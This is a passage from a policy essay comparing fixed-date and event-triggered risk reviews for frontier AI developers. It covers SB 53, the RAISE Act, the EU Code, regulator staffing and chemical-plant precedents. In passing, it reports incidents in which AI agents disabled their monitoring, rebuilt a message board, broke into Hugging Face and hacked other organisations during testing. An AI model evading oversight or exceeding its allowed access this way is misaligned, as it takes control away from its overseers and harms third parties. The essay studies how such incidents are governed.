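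Arnold and Llerena want companies to report events that would change the government's or the public's view of the risk, including unexpected behaviour and security failures, even if nobody was harmed. They would accept a brief notice at first and a fuller account once the company has dealt with the emergency. They also want agencies to be able to revise the list of reportable events, since nobody can write a complete one in advance. OpenAI now supports a stronger SB 53, as The Next Web reports in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

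Companies can also make pausing the default when staff are unsure. On 27 June the evaluation continued because nobody concluded that it had to stop. Under OpenAI's new procedure for the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The rule only works if the system classes the alert as severe, and it will cause some needless interruptions, but it is probably the most useful of the changes OpenAI announced.

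Staff can blow the whistle when managers won't listen. SB 53 protects whistleblowers and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel. However, its protections are aimed at employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, and the first person to notice something odd may be an engineer with a different job. Staff also can't report an event whose importance they haven't understood, which seems to have been part of the problem in May. The EU Code lists non-retaliation and yearly reminders of the whistleblower policy as signs of a healthy risk culture. The experts who chaired its drafting thought existing legal protection was inadequate and asked the AI Office to set up a dedicated whistleblowing channel for AI.

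Outside evaluators can help judge alerts as well as detect problems. Charnock and colleagues want them to check whether staff escalate and review alerts properly. The evaluators would also take serious unresolved concerns to the company's board and, as the practice matures, to a government body if other measures have failed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has committed to an ongoing arrangement of this kind, and OpenAI's Sam Altman has promised independent evaluators access similar to an employee's.

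An invitation gives the company considerable control, though. The investigators who worked in July and August could examine only a period set by OpenAI, which began on 26 June and so excluded the signs from May. OpenAI's own investigation and planned remedies were also outside their remit, and the company could redact non-public information. The investigators took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models, which they valued at about $400,000. They said they knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after the next incident, and that this influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, although they stand by their conclusions. METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents, which The Decoder reports could take weeks or months. With a legal right of access, investigators would not have to worry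 about whether companies would invite them back.

To deter companies from concealing incidents, the expected penalty has to exceed what they would save by staying silent. If disclosing an incident would delay a product and cost $50 million, and a company thinks it has a 20% chance of being caught, only a penalty above $250 million makes disclosure the better choice on financial grounds alone. SB 53's maximum is $1 million per violation. The California lawsuit seeks $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, along with repayment of profits and court orders that could matter far more. The Digital Services Act allows fines of up to 6% of a company's worldwide yearly turnover, which is the right order of magnitude for companies of this size.

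Large penalties can also discourage disclosure if they fall on companies that report their own problems. California's complaint cites OpenAI's October report about agents disabling their monitoring, which may make other developers more reluctant to file such reports. The EU Code states that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but that doesn't stop anyone from using the report's contents against the developer. A legislature could treat prompt reports more leniently and reserve the heaviest fines for concealment. That would give developers a reason to report doubtful cases, provided the law also made clear which events they had to report.

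## How long a changed risk goes unreviewed

When staff miss a trigger, the changed risk goes unreviewed until the next scheduled review, if the law requires one. A simple calculation gives a rough idea of how long that delay lasts and what would shorten it. The inputs are illustrative because nobody has measured them at a frontier AI developer.

### Dates alone, triggers alone, and both

If a company reviews its risks every T days and a risk changes at a random moment between two reviews, the change goes unreviewed for T/2 days on average, or about 183 days for yearly reviews. The delay is one day if the risk changes the day before a review, and almost T days if it changes the day after one.

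Now suppose the company relies on triggers alone. Staff notice a share p of the changes and reassess the risk d days after each one, and nobody ever reviews the others. If p is 0.6 and d is 14, the company reviews six changes in ten within two weeks and never reviews the other four. The 14-day average leaves out those missed changes, so comparing it with 183 days makes triggers look better than they are.

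If the company has both, scheduled reviews pick up what the triggers miss:

average wait ≈ p·d + (1 − p)·T/2

The formula is approximate because a scheduled review sometimes falls within the d days, but with these inputs the error is well under a day.

| Arrangement (illustrative, d = 14) | T | p | Average wait |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Yearly reviews alone | 365 | none | 183 days |
| Yearly reviews and triggers | 365 | 0.6 | 81 days |
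| Six-monthly reviews and the same triggers | 180 | 0.6 | 44 days |
| Yearly reviews and better triggers | 365 | 0.9 | 31 days |

Of the 81 days in the second row, 73 come from changes that staff failed to notice. A faster response helps only with the changes they did notice, so cutting d from 14 days to seven shortens the average by only about four days. Response speed can still decide the outcome of a single case. OpenAI's agents had rebuilt their message board by 8 July and broke into Hugging Face on 11 July, so even a seven-day response to the rebuilding would have been too late.

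Raising p to 0.9 helps more than halving the review interval, but it would be difficult. Even to match six-monthly reviews, the company would have to raise p from 0.6 to about 0.82. Legislators can halve the interval by changing a number in a statute, but they can't simply order staff to notice more.

Waits also vary widely around the average. In the 81-day case, one change in five still waits more than six months for review. A company with ten such changes a year would have about two unreviewed at any time, compared with five under yearly reviews alone. Under triggers alone, the backlog would grow by four changes every year.

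### When the review misses the problem too

So far, every scheduled review finds every change that is there to find. Real reviews don't, for instance when the reviewer only rereads the safety framework. Let q be the probability that a review finds the problem. On average, (1 − q)/q reviews fail before one succeeds, and each failure adds another T days:

calendar wait = T/2 + T(1 − q)/q

If q is 0.5 and reviews are yearly, the wait averages 183 + 365, or about 548 days. When the original triggers are also in place, the overall average is about 227 days, up from 81, and one change in ten goes unreviewed for more than two years.

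Better reviews can then help more than extra ones. Raising q from 0.5 to 0.9 cuts the 227 days to about 98, while halving the interval cuts them to 116. Reviewing more often can also make each review less thorough. A yearly review that finds 80% of problems leaves the same calendar wait, about 274 days, as a six-monthly review that finds 50%. If doubling the number of reviews lowered the detection rate that much, the company would pay for twice as many reviews without shortening the wait. Anthropic gave a similar reason for abandoning its three-month cycle.

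These results assume that changes are equally likely on any day. In practice, many arrive with a release, and these wait longest when a review is held just before the release. The results also assume that each change matters equally and lasts until somebody reviews it, that each review has the same chance of success however many earlier ones failed, and that changes the triggers miss are no harder for reviewers to find than others.

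That final assumption is the least believable. Suppose half of all changes are conspicuous, such as a new product feature, and half are subtle, such as a gradual rise in a model's ability to conceal its actions. Triggers catch 90% of the conspicuous changes and 30% of the subtle ones. A review has an 80% chance of finding a conspicuous change and a 20% chance of finding a subtle one. p and q still average 0.6 and 0.5, but the average wait rises from 227 days to about 597 because most of the changes that triggers miss are now subtle, and reviewers keep missing them year after year.

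A change in risk that no reviewer knows how to look for would go unreviewed indefinitely, however short the interval between reviews. A scheduled review therefore adds most when it uses different evidence from that used to trigger event-driven reassessments.

### What control engineers found

Control engineers face a similar choice. A controller keeps a quantity, such as the position of a motor, close to a target, and can correct it either at fixed times or whenever it has drifted too far. *Comparison of Periodic and Event Based Sampling for First-Order Stochastic Systems* (Åström and Bernhardsson, 1999) studies both methods in a very simple case, where the quantity wanders at random and each correction returns it exactly to the target. The paper measures performance by the variance, which here is the average squared distance from the target.

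In suitable units, the expected squared distance equals the time since the last correction. With a correction every T units of time, it rises from zero to T between corrections, so the variance averages T/2. The event-based controller corrects only when the quantity reaches a set limit. If that limit makes corrections T apart on average, the variance is T/6. Event-based control thus has one third of the variance for the same number of corrections, because it makes none when the quantity has barely moved.

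The paper also gives a larger factor, about 4.7, for a comparison with a conventional periodic controller, which applies a steady push between measurements instead of an instant reset. The factor of three is fairer because it comes from comparing two controllers that make the same kind of correction and differ only in when they make it.

But the event-based controller has to detect when the quantity reaches the limit, so it must measure continuously. Åström and Bernhardsson accept that a real device would check at short fixed intervals, and they show that this makes little difference if the checks are much more frequent than the corrections. The method reduces the number of corrections but not the work of observation. An AI company could likewise do fewer full reassessments, but only if it measured the risk almost continuously between them. The EU Code's lighter evaluations could do some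 of that measuring, for abilities that a quick automated test can detect.

The advantage also shrinks when signals go missing. Blind and Allgöwer (2011), in *Trading loss against delay in Networked Control Systems*, give formulas for a controller that receives its signals over an unreliable network. If a share m of the signals is lost, and leaving aside transmission delay, the variance is:

- fixed times: T/2 + T·m/(1 − m)
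- event-based: T/6 + T·m/(1 − m)

The second term has the same form as the one for failed reviews, with m in place of 1 − q. If the event-based system loses a quarter of its signals and the periodic one loses none, the two perform equally well. If the event-based system loses 40%, the share of changes that triggers missed in the first example, its variance is 0.83T, against 0.5T for the periodic system. Even this comparison is too favorable to triggers, because the wandering quantity eventually sets off another signal, while a company that overlooks a single theft of model weights may get no second warning. If both systems lose the same share, however, the event-based one performs better. For AI regulation, the choice between them therefore depends heavily on whether companies miss triggers more often than reviewers miss problems, and nobody has the data to settle that.

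The advantage of event triggers can disappear even with perfect signals. In *Analysis of Time- versus Event-Triggered Consensus for a Single-Integrator Multi-Agent System*, Meister, Aurzada and colleagues (2022) studied a group of devices that try to stay in agreement, where a signal from any one of them resets the whole group. They proved that fixed times work better beyond a certain number of devices. An AI developer resembles neither system closely. The factor of three is a good argument for acting on reliable measurements, but not a reason to expect a law based on triggers to perform three times as well.

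### The intervals against the pace of AI

Whether 81 days is too long depends on how much can change in that time. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 within minutes of each other, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, after a preview for selected partners that Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) describe in *AISN #77*. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) shows that GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 were also out by 24 October.

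OpenAI had reached GPT-6.2 by the end of November. Including GPT-5.5, it released at least four new versions in the less than 300 days after GPT-5.3-Codex, an average of at least one every 75 days. At that rate, OpenAI would release about two versions while a changed risk went unreviewed for 183 days, and about seven if the delay were 548 days.

Each model release comes with a new transparency report, but a company that must review its framework only once a year could release four or five models before having to reconsider its thresholds and procedures.

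Release dates are a poor guide to how much better each model is. METR, which evaluates AI models, measures their time horizon, the length of task a model can complete half the time, based on how long the task takes a person. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, reports that the time horizon of recent models had been doubling about every three and a half months, compared with seven months in METR's original estimate. At the faster rate, it grows by a factor of about 1.7 in 81 days, 3.3 in six months and more than 10 in a year.

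METR's newest evidence of acceleration concerns pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text before the training that turns it into an assistant. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analyses figures that OpenAI published for 13 of its models, all tested on the same sample of the company's own code. On the paper's fitted line, loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since, about seven times faster. A year's progress at the old rate now takes about 51 days, so loss falls further during an 81-day wait than it used to in a year.

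Shortening every review interval sevenfold on this basis would be a mistake. gw (2026), a commenter on LessWrong, argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had struggled to scale pretraining for two years and then released the accumulated improvements together around March. If so, part of the steep stretch is catch-up and may not last. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions a suspicion that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact. He doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits the test sample is small.

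Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two broader capability indexes stayed on trend while OpenAI's loss departed from it. METR tentatively suggests that this happened because models differ in how much they gain from producing longer answers. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, Epoch AI found an earlier speed-up in three of four measures, around the time that models trained to reason step by step arrived, but no acceleration in the fourth.

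A model can also become much more capable without its loss changing. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning after pretraining.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed using loss as a trigger. Each company would commit not to pass an agreed limit, based on loss and other measurements, until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Loss is easier to determine than effective compute, the measure in Anthropic's old fourfold rule, so outsiders could more easily tell when a company had reached the limit. But a trigger based on loss alone would have missed the step from GPT-4o to o3. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer raises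 the same problem, publishes the company's loss curve and calls for safeguards against the measure's weaknesses. One such weakness, Lorica reports, is that a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning instead.

The disagreement about acceleration affects how much shorter the review intervals should be, but it does little to support a yearly interval. Even at METR's older, slower estimate, the length of task a model can complete more than triples between yearly reviews. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure, so p and q in the calculation may be falling just when a shorter T would be most useful.

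### Why a yearly safety report added updates

A yearly cycle has already proved too slow for the International AI Safety Report, which reviews the evidence on AI's capabilities and risks and has the support of more than 30 countries and international organisations. The first edition appeared in January 2025, and an interim "Key Update" was out by 15 October. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) explain in the update that they published it because significant changes can happen within months and sometimes weeks.

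Much had changed by the time of the update. In a year, the time horizon of the best models had risen from 18 minutes to more than two hours. Several developers had also released models with extra safeguards, as a precaution against their use for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* describes models that reason step by step as a recent development with uncertain implications in January. By October, millions of people were using them every day.

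A second update, on technical safeguards and risk management, followed on 25 November, according to the *Second key update* (2025) from Australia's Department of Industry. The next full edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), came out in February, and each section describes what had changed since the previous edition.

The report kept its yearly edition and added shorter updates on the subjects that had changed most. The first update still came about nine months after the first edition, but the second followed only six weeks later. A safety framework could work the same way, with a full review once a year and a narrower one whenever a particular threshold or safeguard looked out of date. The comparison is limited, though, because updating a summary of published research doesn't delay a product, while a developer that finds its framework out of date may have to hold back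 a model.

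## What each approach asks of regulators

Shorter intervals and more sensitive triggers would both mean more work for regulators, who have hired few people to do it. Fixed dates make the work easy to plan. An agency that expects ten companies to file every quarter can hire for that load, and a clerk can keep track of the filings. Under an event-driven rule, the same agency might receive nothing for four months and then six reports in a week. It would also need staff who can read a test result or an AI agent's logs and judge whether a change in risk was material.

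In New York and Illinois, a missed filing is also easier and quicker to punish than an unreported incident. Under the New York State Senate and Illinois General Assembly texts, the agency can hold a hearing and fine a developer $1,000 for each day its disclosure statement, a form that lists names and addresses, is missing. The attorney general has to go to court over an unreported incident.

### The offices and their staff

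California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) receives incident reports and summaries of internal-use risk through an online portal, according to its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. The governor's budget for 2026–27 proposed two positions and $618,000 a year for this work, according to the California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026). Cal OES has 1,914 positions in total.

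California's Department of Justice, which enforces SB 53, would get eight positions and $2.2 million. The imbalance between the department and Cal OES is partly an unintended result of late changes to the bill. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) gives the department's estimate that it would need eight staff for work that included setting up reporting channels and reviewing incident reports. At the time, the bill's supporters still said incident reports would go to the attorney general. The final act sends them to Cal OES, but the amendments came so late that the legislature's cost analysis left Cal OES out.

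New York's Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) hired its first full-time employee in September 2026, a little over three months before the RAISE Act takes effect (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). It has since opened registration for large frontier developers, who must register by 1 January. On 17 November, the state's attorney general announced a separate unit to enforce the act (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*).

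Illinois divides the work between its emergency management agency and its attorney general. Developers there and in New York pay pro rata shares of the cost of administering the acts, while California's proposed funding would come from the state's general fund. Illinois also lets its agency bill developers for any deficit from earlier years. That suits an unpredictable workload, because an agency that overspends during a crisis can recover the money afterwards without asking the legislature.

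The EU AI Office is much larger. According to Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, it had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, before its full powers began on 2 August 2026. Those powers let it demand information from developers and, where necessary, access to their models.

The two units that do the most to supervise advanced models had 71 people between them at that point. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that the European Commission expects to add about 40 posts in those units during 2027. McNeil's *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (2026) describes 38 additional people who will begin monitoring AI companies. These are probably the same posts, so many of the new staff may not start until 2027.

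Outside experts think the Office needs more staff. In a statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, the chairs of the EU Code's drafting wanted 100 people in the safety unit and 200 working on the whole AI Act. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the think tank Pour Demain recommended having at least 160 people by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models. Even with 40 more people, the two units would have about 111.

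Hiring is an obstacle as well as money. The chairs complained of slow recruitment and of pay too low to compete for technical specialists. They pointed to Britain's AI Security Institute, which approaches candidates directly and pays them well above normal government rates. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* described a search for a lead scientific adviser, with applications having closed in December 2024. On the eve of enforcement in 2026, Politis reported that Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor, had the job. The Office can also call on a panel of 60 independent scientists, who may be the quickest source of extra judgement when several difficult cases arrive at once.

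### A year's documents

The estimate below is a rough count of what regulators would have to read. It assumes ten large frontier developers, each releasing three new models a year and changing its safety framework once. It also assumes that all ten follow the EU Code and keep to the states' default three-month schedule for internal-use summaries. It includes only one six-monthly update to the AI Office per developer each year, because a new model will often replace the old one before a second update is due.

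| Document | Sum | In 2026 | Once all the duties apply |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Internal-use summaries, California | 10 × 4 | 40 | 40 |
| Internal-use summaries, New York | 10 × 4 | 0 | 40 |
| Internal-use summaries, Illinois | 10 × 4 | 0 | 40 |
| Disclosure statements, New York | 10 ÷ 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Disclosure statements, Illinois | 10 × 1 | 0 | 10 |
| Audit reports, Illinois | 10 × 1 | 0 | 10 |
| Model Reports on new models, EU | 10 × 3 | 30 | 30 |
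| Six-monthly Model Report updates, EU | 10 × 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Changed frameworks, EU | 10 × 1 | 10 | 10 |
| **Total sent to regulators** | | **90** | **195** |

State officials would also want to read roughly 40 documents that developers publish but don't have to send them: 30 transparency reports and ten changed frameworks. The totals exclude incident reports and event-driven updates to Model Reports, because nobody can predict how many there will be. Ten developers is the middle of the range that the Code's chairs assumed for Europe. It is probably high for the states now, since only a handful of models exceed the states' threshold, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

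Suppose an official needs five working days to read a summary, compare it with the previous one and question the company. California's 40 summaries would then take 200 days, a little under half of two people's working days in a year. If each Model Report or update takes 40 days and each framework takes 20, the AI Office's 50 documents would take 1,800 days, or about eight full-time staff. Both offices could manage this workload, although two people at Cal OES may not have the technical background to do it well.

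The Illinois act requires authorities to review the incident reports that developers file, but only to receive the internal-use summaries and keep them secure. No official has to reply to a summary, whereas bank regulators had to respond to living wills. In California, outsiders would struggle to find out whether anyone had read a summary, because SB 53 exempts both summaries and incident reports from the state's public records law, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53*. A company could file on time for years without any official noticing that its summaries had stopped making sense.

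Much of the work is also duplicated. Of the 195 documents, 120 are internal-use summaries, and a company may send three states nearly the same summary. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states exchange confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. One qualified team reading 40 summaries for all three states could spend three times as long on each.

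Illinois's yearly audits move some of the review work to the private sector, but specialists are no easier to find there. In *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), Latham & Watkins expects few firms to qualify as auditors at first. Financial auditors may not understand AI safety, and AI safety researchers may have no experience with formal audits or may lack the independence the act requires.

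A drawback of fixed dates is that all the developers' reports can fall due together. If all ten developers count their quarters from 1 January, Cal OES receives ten summaries at the end of March, which is five weeks' work for two people, and then very little until the end of June. Regulators can fix this by giving each company a different due month, though California could only suggest one.

### When several reports arrive at once

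Event-driven work is harder to spread evenly over the year. An agency that receives 24 incident reports a year, each needing ten days' investigation, would have 240 days of work, only slightly more than one person's working year. If the reports arrived independently, at an average of two a month, six or more would arrive in about one month in 60. An agency might reasonably accept that.

But incidents in this industry don't seem to be independent. McNeil reports that on 31 July 2026 Anthropic said its models had hacked into three other organisations during testing, days after OpenAI disclosed an attack by its own models. One company's disclosure probably prompts others to search their logs, and a new way of defeating safeguards may work on several companies' models. Six reports in one week would keep two officials busy for six weeks, while the governor, the press and the other states all wanted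 answers from them.

The first reports would also contain little detail. Developers in New York and Illinois must report within 72 hours, when they may know little more than that something went wrong, and neither state requires them to amend the report when they learn more. Officials would have to ask companies for more information, decide which cases mattered most, and leave the rest. Requiring reports of near misses as well would give officials better warning but also more reports to sort, many of them about events that turned out to be harmless.

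Some triggers depend on changes that no company reports. If a researcher publishes a better test for dangerous biological knowledge, the EU Code may require several companies to update their Model Reports, but the AI Office can enforce that only if someone there has read the research. The Code's chairs found that the Office's staff were excellent but so busy with urgent deadlines that following the frontier of AI was nobody's job. They recommended a separate foresight unit to do it. Too many fixed dates can therefore make an office worse at noticing events, and adding a quarterly review to a small agency's duties may do this unless the agency also gets more staff.

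### Dates for the rules themselves

Regulators also have to review their own rules, and legislators have mostly set fixed dates for those reviews too. SB 53's definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer determine which models and companies the act covers. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the California Department of Technology must recommend whether to change them. The department took public comments until 1 June 2026.

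The department must consider federal and international thresholds and the views of academics, industry and others. It must also consider whether a company could know before training a model that the act will cover it, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders could verify the answer. These criteria conflict. A company knows roughly how much computing power it will use before training, which favours a threshold like 10²⁶ operations, but outsiders usually have to estimate the figure. A definition based on what a model can do would correspond more closely to the danger, but nobody can apply it until the model exists.

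A review is needed because the number of models above a fixed threshold rises as computing gets cheaper. Crowell & Moring cites projections of about 30 models above 10²⁶ operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The $500 million revenue test should keep the number of large frontier developers from growing as fast. Still, if the number of developers tripled to 30, the yearly total in the table would rise to 585, and Californian summaries alone would need 600 days of work from two people who can supply about 440. The Code's chairs feared that the EU's lower threshold of 10²⁵ would soon cover hundreds of models. They suggested that the Commission raise it, use measures other than computing power, or let companies contest their inclusion quickly.

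California's department can only recommend changes. The bill's supporters had described a version that let the attorney general update the definition of a large developer by regulation, but under the final act only the legislature can change it. The act also doesn't specify any event that would require the department to reassess early. If someone showed in February 2027 how to train a dangerous model with a tenth of the computing power, the department could recommend a change at once, but its next report would not be due until January 2028.

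For the EU Code, the chairs proposed reviews at regular intervals, such as every two years, mainly so that companies would know when to expect changes. They also proposed emergency updates that could take effect immediately, but only in very rare cases. Between reviews, the AI Office would publish guidance on how to apply the Code to new developments. The Code was published in July 2025, so the first review on a two-year cycle would be in mid-2027.

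California has three reports due by 1 January 2027. The Department of Technology must submit its recommendations, Cal OES must summarise the year's incidents, and the attorney general must begin yearly reports on whistleblower disclosures, under Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*. New York's office must start reporting in January 2028, and Illinois's agency a year later. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* lists due dates for the definitions report up to 2039, with all the filing dates still blank.

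### How American agencies have kept such dates

Older laws show what can happen to a schedule like that. The Clean Air Act tells the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review its air quality standards for six common pollutants every five years, counting from the end of 1980. The agency has to finish the review on time even if it decides to leave the standard alone. These are the years in which it completed decisions on the standards that protect health, up to 2020:

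| Pollutant | Decisions completed | Gaps in years |
|---|---|---|
| Ozone | 1993, 1997, 2008, 2015, 2020 | 4, 11, 7, 5 |
| Particulate matter | 1987, 1997, 2006, 2012, 2020 | 10, 9, 6, 8 |
| Nitrogen dioxide | 1985, 1996, 2010, 2018 | 11, 14, 8 |
| Carbon monoxide | 1985, 1994, 2011 | 9, 17 |
| Sulphur dioxide | 1996, 2010, 2019 | 14, 9 |
| Lead | 2008, 2016 | 8 |

Only one of the 16 gaps, the four years between the ozone decisions of 1993 and 1997, was clearly within the limit. The ozone review that ended in 2020 missed it by about two months. The other gaps exceeded it by a year or more, and the typical gap was about nine years.

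The amount of work explains part of the delay. EPA staff have to assemble the new research on a pollutant, estimate how much of it people breathe and how it affects them, and take their drafts to an independent scientific committee. They then publish a proposal and answer the comments on it. Five years is a tight schedule for this, and the agency has six pollutants to review. A stricter standard can also cost industry a great deal, so an EPA administrator may see little advantage in finishing early.

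The EPA also missed the deadline on a less demanding schedule, the one for pesticides. Federal law requires it to review each registered pesticide every 15 years to check that the product still meets current safety standards. The first round covered 726 cases, each a single active ingredient or a group of related ones, and was due by 1 October 2022. More than 100 were unfinished on that date. The agency blamed late data from manufacturers, the COVID-19 pandemic and the growing share of its resources taken up by lawsuits. It had also fallen far behind in assessing the effects on endangered species. Congress moved the deadline to 1 October 2026.

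A frontier AI review is a smaller job than either of these, and California's definitions report is smaller still. But a shortage of specialists, companies' control of the data, and decisions that someone will dislike would delay an AI regulator too. A longer interval doesn't remove these problems, as the 15-year pesticide cycle shows.

Fixed review dates are useful even when regulators miss them, because outsiders can then go to court. The Clean Air Act lets citizens sue the EPA for failing to perform a duty that the law does not leave to its discretion, such as completing a review every five years. The EPA set its lead standard in 1978 and had still not completed a review when the Missouri Coalition for the Environment sued in 2004. The following year, a federal court ordered the agency to finish one by 2008. After that review, the EPA made the standard ten times stricter. It had missed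 its deadlines for more than two decades, but without them the group would have had a much weaker case.

The Clean Air Act allows the EPA to review a standard before five years have passed but does not oblige it to. Someone who thinks new evidence calls for an early review can petition the agency and challenge a refusal in court. They then have to persuade a judge that the refusal was unreasonable, on a scientific question where judges usually defer to the agency. If officials never recognised the evidence as important, there may be no decision to challenge.

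Lawsuits let plaintiffs influence which reviews an agency does first. An agency under a court order to finish one review will take staff from another that may matter more. The EPA's complaint about pesticide litigation suggests this can make the backlog worse.

For AI, the advantage applies more to regulators' deadlines than to companies'. If the Department of Technology still hasn't made its first filing by February, anyone can see that, and a court could probably order the department to file. A company that skips its yearly framework review is safer, because the New York and Illinois acts give private citizens no right to sue over violations. An outsider who suspected a missed review would have to persuade the attorney general to take the case.

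## Whether combining dates and triggers closes the gaps

A combined design uses triggers to respond quickly and fixed dates to catch changes that staff miss. In the earlier calculation, the average wait under a yearly review fell from 183 days to 81 when it was combined with triggers that caught six in ten changes.

An annual review can also test whether the triggers work. The reviewer can ask which triggers staff acted on during the year, then search the company's records for events they should have acted on and didn't. Finding three unreported cases of a model reaching the internet, for example, would suggest that the company drafted the trigger badly or that staff ignored it. If the rules relied only on triggers, nobody would have to make that search. The year's incidents also help the reviewer decide where to spend time, since a filter that failed twice probably deserves more attention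 than one that worked.

Combining fixed reviews with triggers helps only if the two fail for different reasons. Legislators can make both fail for the same reason by drafting the rule badly, and companies can do so even when the rule is good.

### Drafting the rule

American regulators of hazardous chemical plants faced most of the drafting choices decades ago. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) mainly protects workers, and the EPA mainly protects people and the environment outside the plant. *Williams Geismar Olefins Plant Reboiler Rupture and Fire* (2016), an accident report by the federal Chemical Safety Board (CSB), describes two duties that both agencies impose. A plant must carry out a process hazard analysis, a systematic study of what could go wrong, and repeat or revalidate it at least every five years. It must also carry out a management-of-change review before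 it alters a covered process, for example by installing different equipment.

The EPA also requires the plant to file a risk management plan (RMP) with the agency. The EPA's *When must RMPs be submitted, updated, and corrected?* gives the deadlines for the plan, and the Code of Federal Regulations' *Review and update* gives the deadlines for the plant's estimate of how far away a release could cause harm.

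| Duty | Latest date | Trigger | Deadline after the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process hazard analysis | Every five years | None of its own, but a change review can call for one | Set by the change review |
| Management-of-change review | None | Planned change to a covered process | Before the change |
| Full update of the plan | Every five years | A newly used substance exceeds the threshold quantity | By the time it exceeds the threshold |
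| Full update of the plan | Every five years | A change that requires a revised hazard analysis | Six months |
| Estimate of how far harm could reach | Every five years | A change likely to at least double or halve the distance | Six months |
| Accident history in the plan | With the full update | A reportable accident | Six months |

These rules may soon change. Spencer Fane's *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026) describes an EPA proposal to rescind several 2024 amendments. As of August, a final rule was expected later in the year.

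Legislators first have to decide whether a triggered review resets the deadline for the next full review. In the EPA scheme, a full update restarts the five-year period, whatever prompted it, while a correction to the accident history or the emergency contacts does not. Suppose an AI developer reviews everything each January. In February an engineer loosens the permissions of its internal AI agents without telling the safety team. In November a filter fails, and the company reviews the filter. If that narrow review resets the deadline, the next full review moves from January to the following November, and the permissions go unexamined for 21 months instead of 11. Under the same rule, a company with an incident every ten months would never have to hold a full review.

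Regulators can sensibly give a company credit for work it has done, whatever prompted it. Chemical plants must also audit their compliance every three years. EPA's *Does a five-year update satisfy the requirement to conduct a compliance audit?* explains that updating the plan can count as an audit if the owner also checks compliance, writes a report of the findings and documents a response to each.

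A scheduled review can't catch a change that staff have overlooked if the company may skip the review whenever it decides that nothing has changed. The EU Code allows companies to skip some six-monthly updates on this basis. Triggers depend on the same judgement, so staff who have overlooked a change will fail to start a triggered review and then skip the scheduled one in good faith. The title of EPA's *No Procedure for Requesting RMP Five-Year Review Extension* suggests that the American chemical rules are stricter. A shorter review would be a better concession for AI. The company could rerun a fixed set of tests and have someone from outside the monitoring team read a random sample of logs. If neither turned up anything, the company could postpone the rest of the review.

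A narrow triggered review is faster but may stop too soon. After a reportable accident, a plant must add the details to the accident history and incident investigation sections of its plan. It need not revise the other sections unless it also changes the facility in a way that requires a full update. This requirement seems too narrow, since an accident often means that someone's analysis was wrong.

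An AI developer's review should at least cover everything that relied on the failed assumption. If a model escapes from a test environment, the company should examine every test that uses the same isolation method. It should also record what it left out and why, so that the next scheduled reviewer can start with those omissions.

The rule about distance is an example of a precise trigger. If a plant stores more chlorine, an engineer can estimate how far a toxic cloud would travel and compare the result with the old figure, and an inspector can repeat the calculation. AI has few measures this dependable. The six-month deadline would also suit AI poorly, because AI systems can improve so much in that time. The duty to review a change before making it would suit AI much better.

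Someone outside the company may need the power to order an early review. The EU's Seveso III Directive covers sites with large quantities of dangerous substances. Under the Directive, operators of the most hazardous sites must review their safety reports at least every five years, after a major accident, and before modifications that could significantly affect the danger. The authorities can also request a review when new facts or technical knowledge justify it, including knowledge from near misses.

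SB 53 leaves the decision to start an early framework review with the developer. A regulator may know something the company doesn't, such as the details of a confidential incident at a competitor. With a power like the one in Seveso III, it could ask for a review without waiting for the company to notice the risk. The regulator should have to give reasons and name the risk it wants examined. Otherwise, an overly cautious agency might demand a full review after every negative news story.

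### What happened at Geismar

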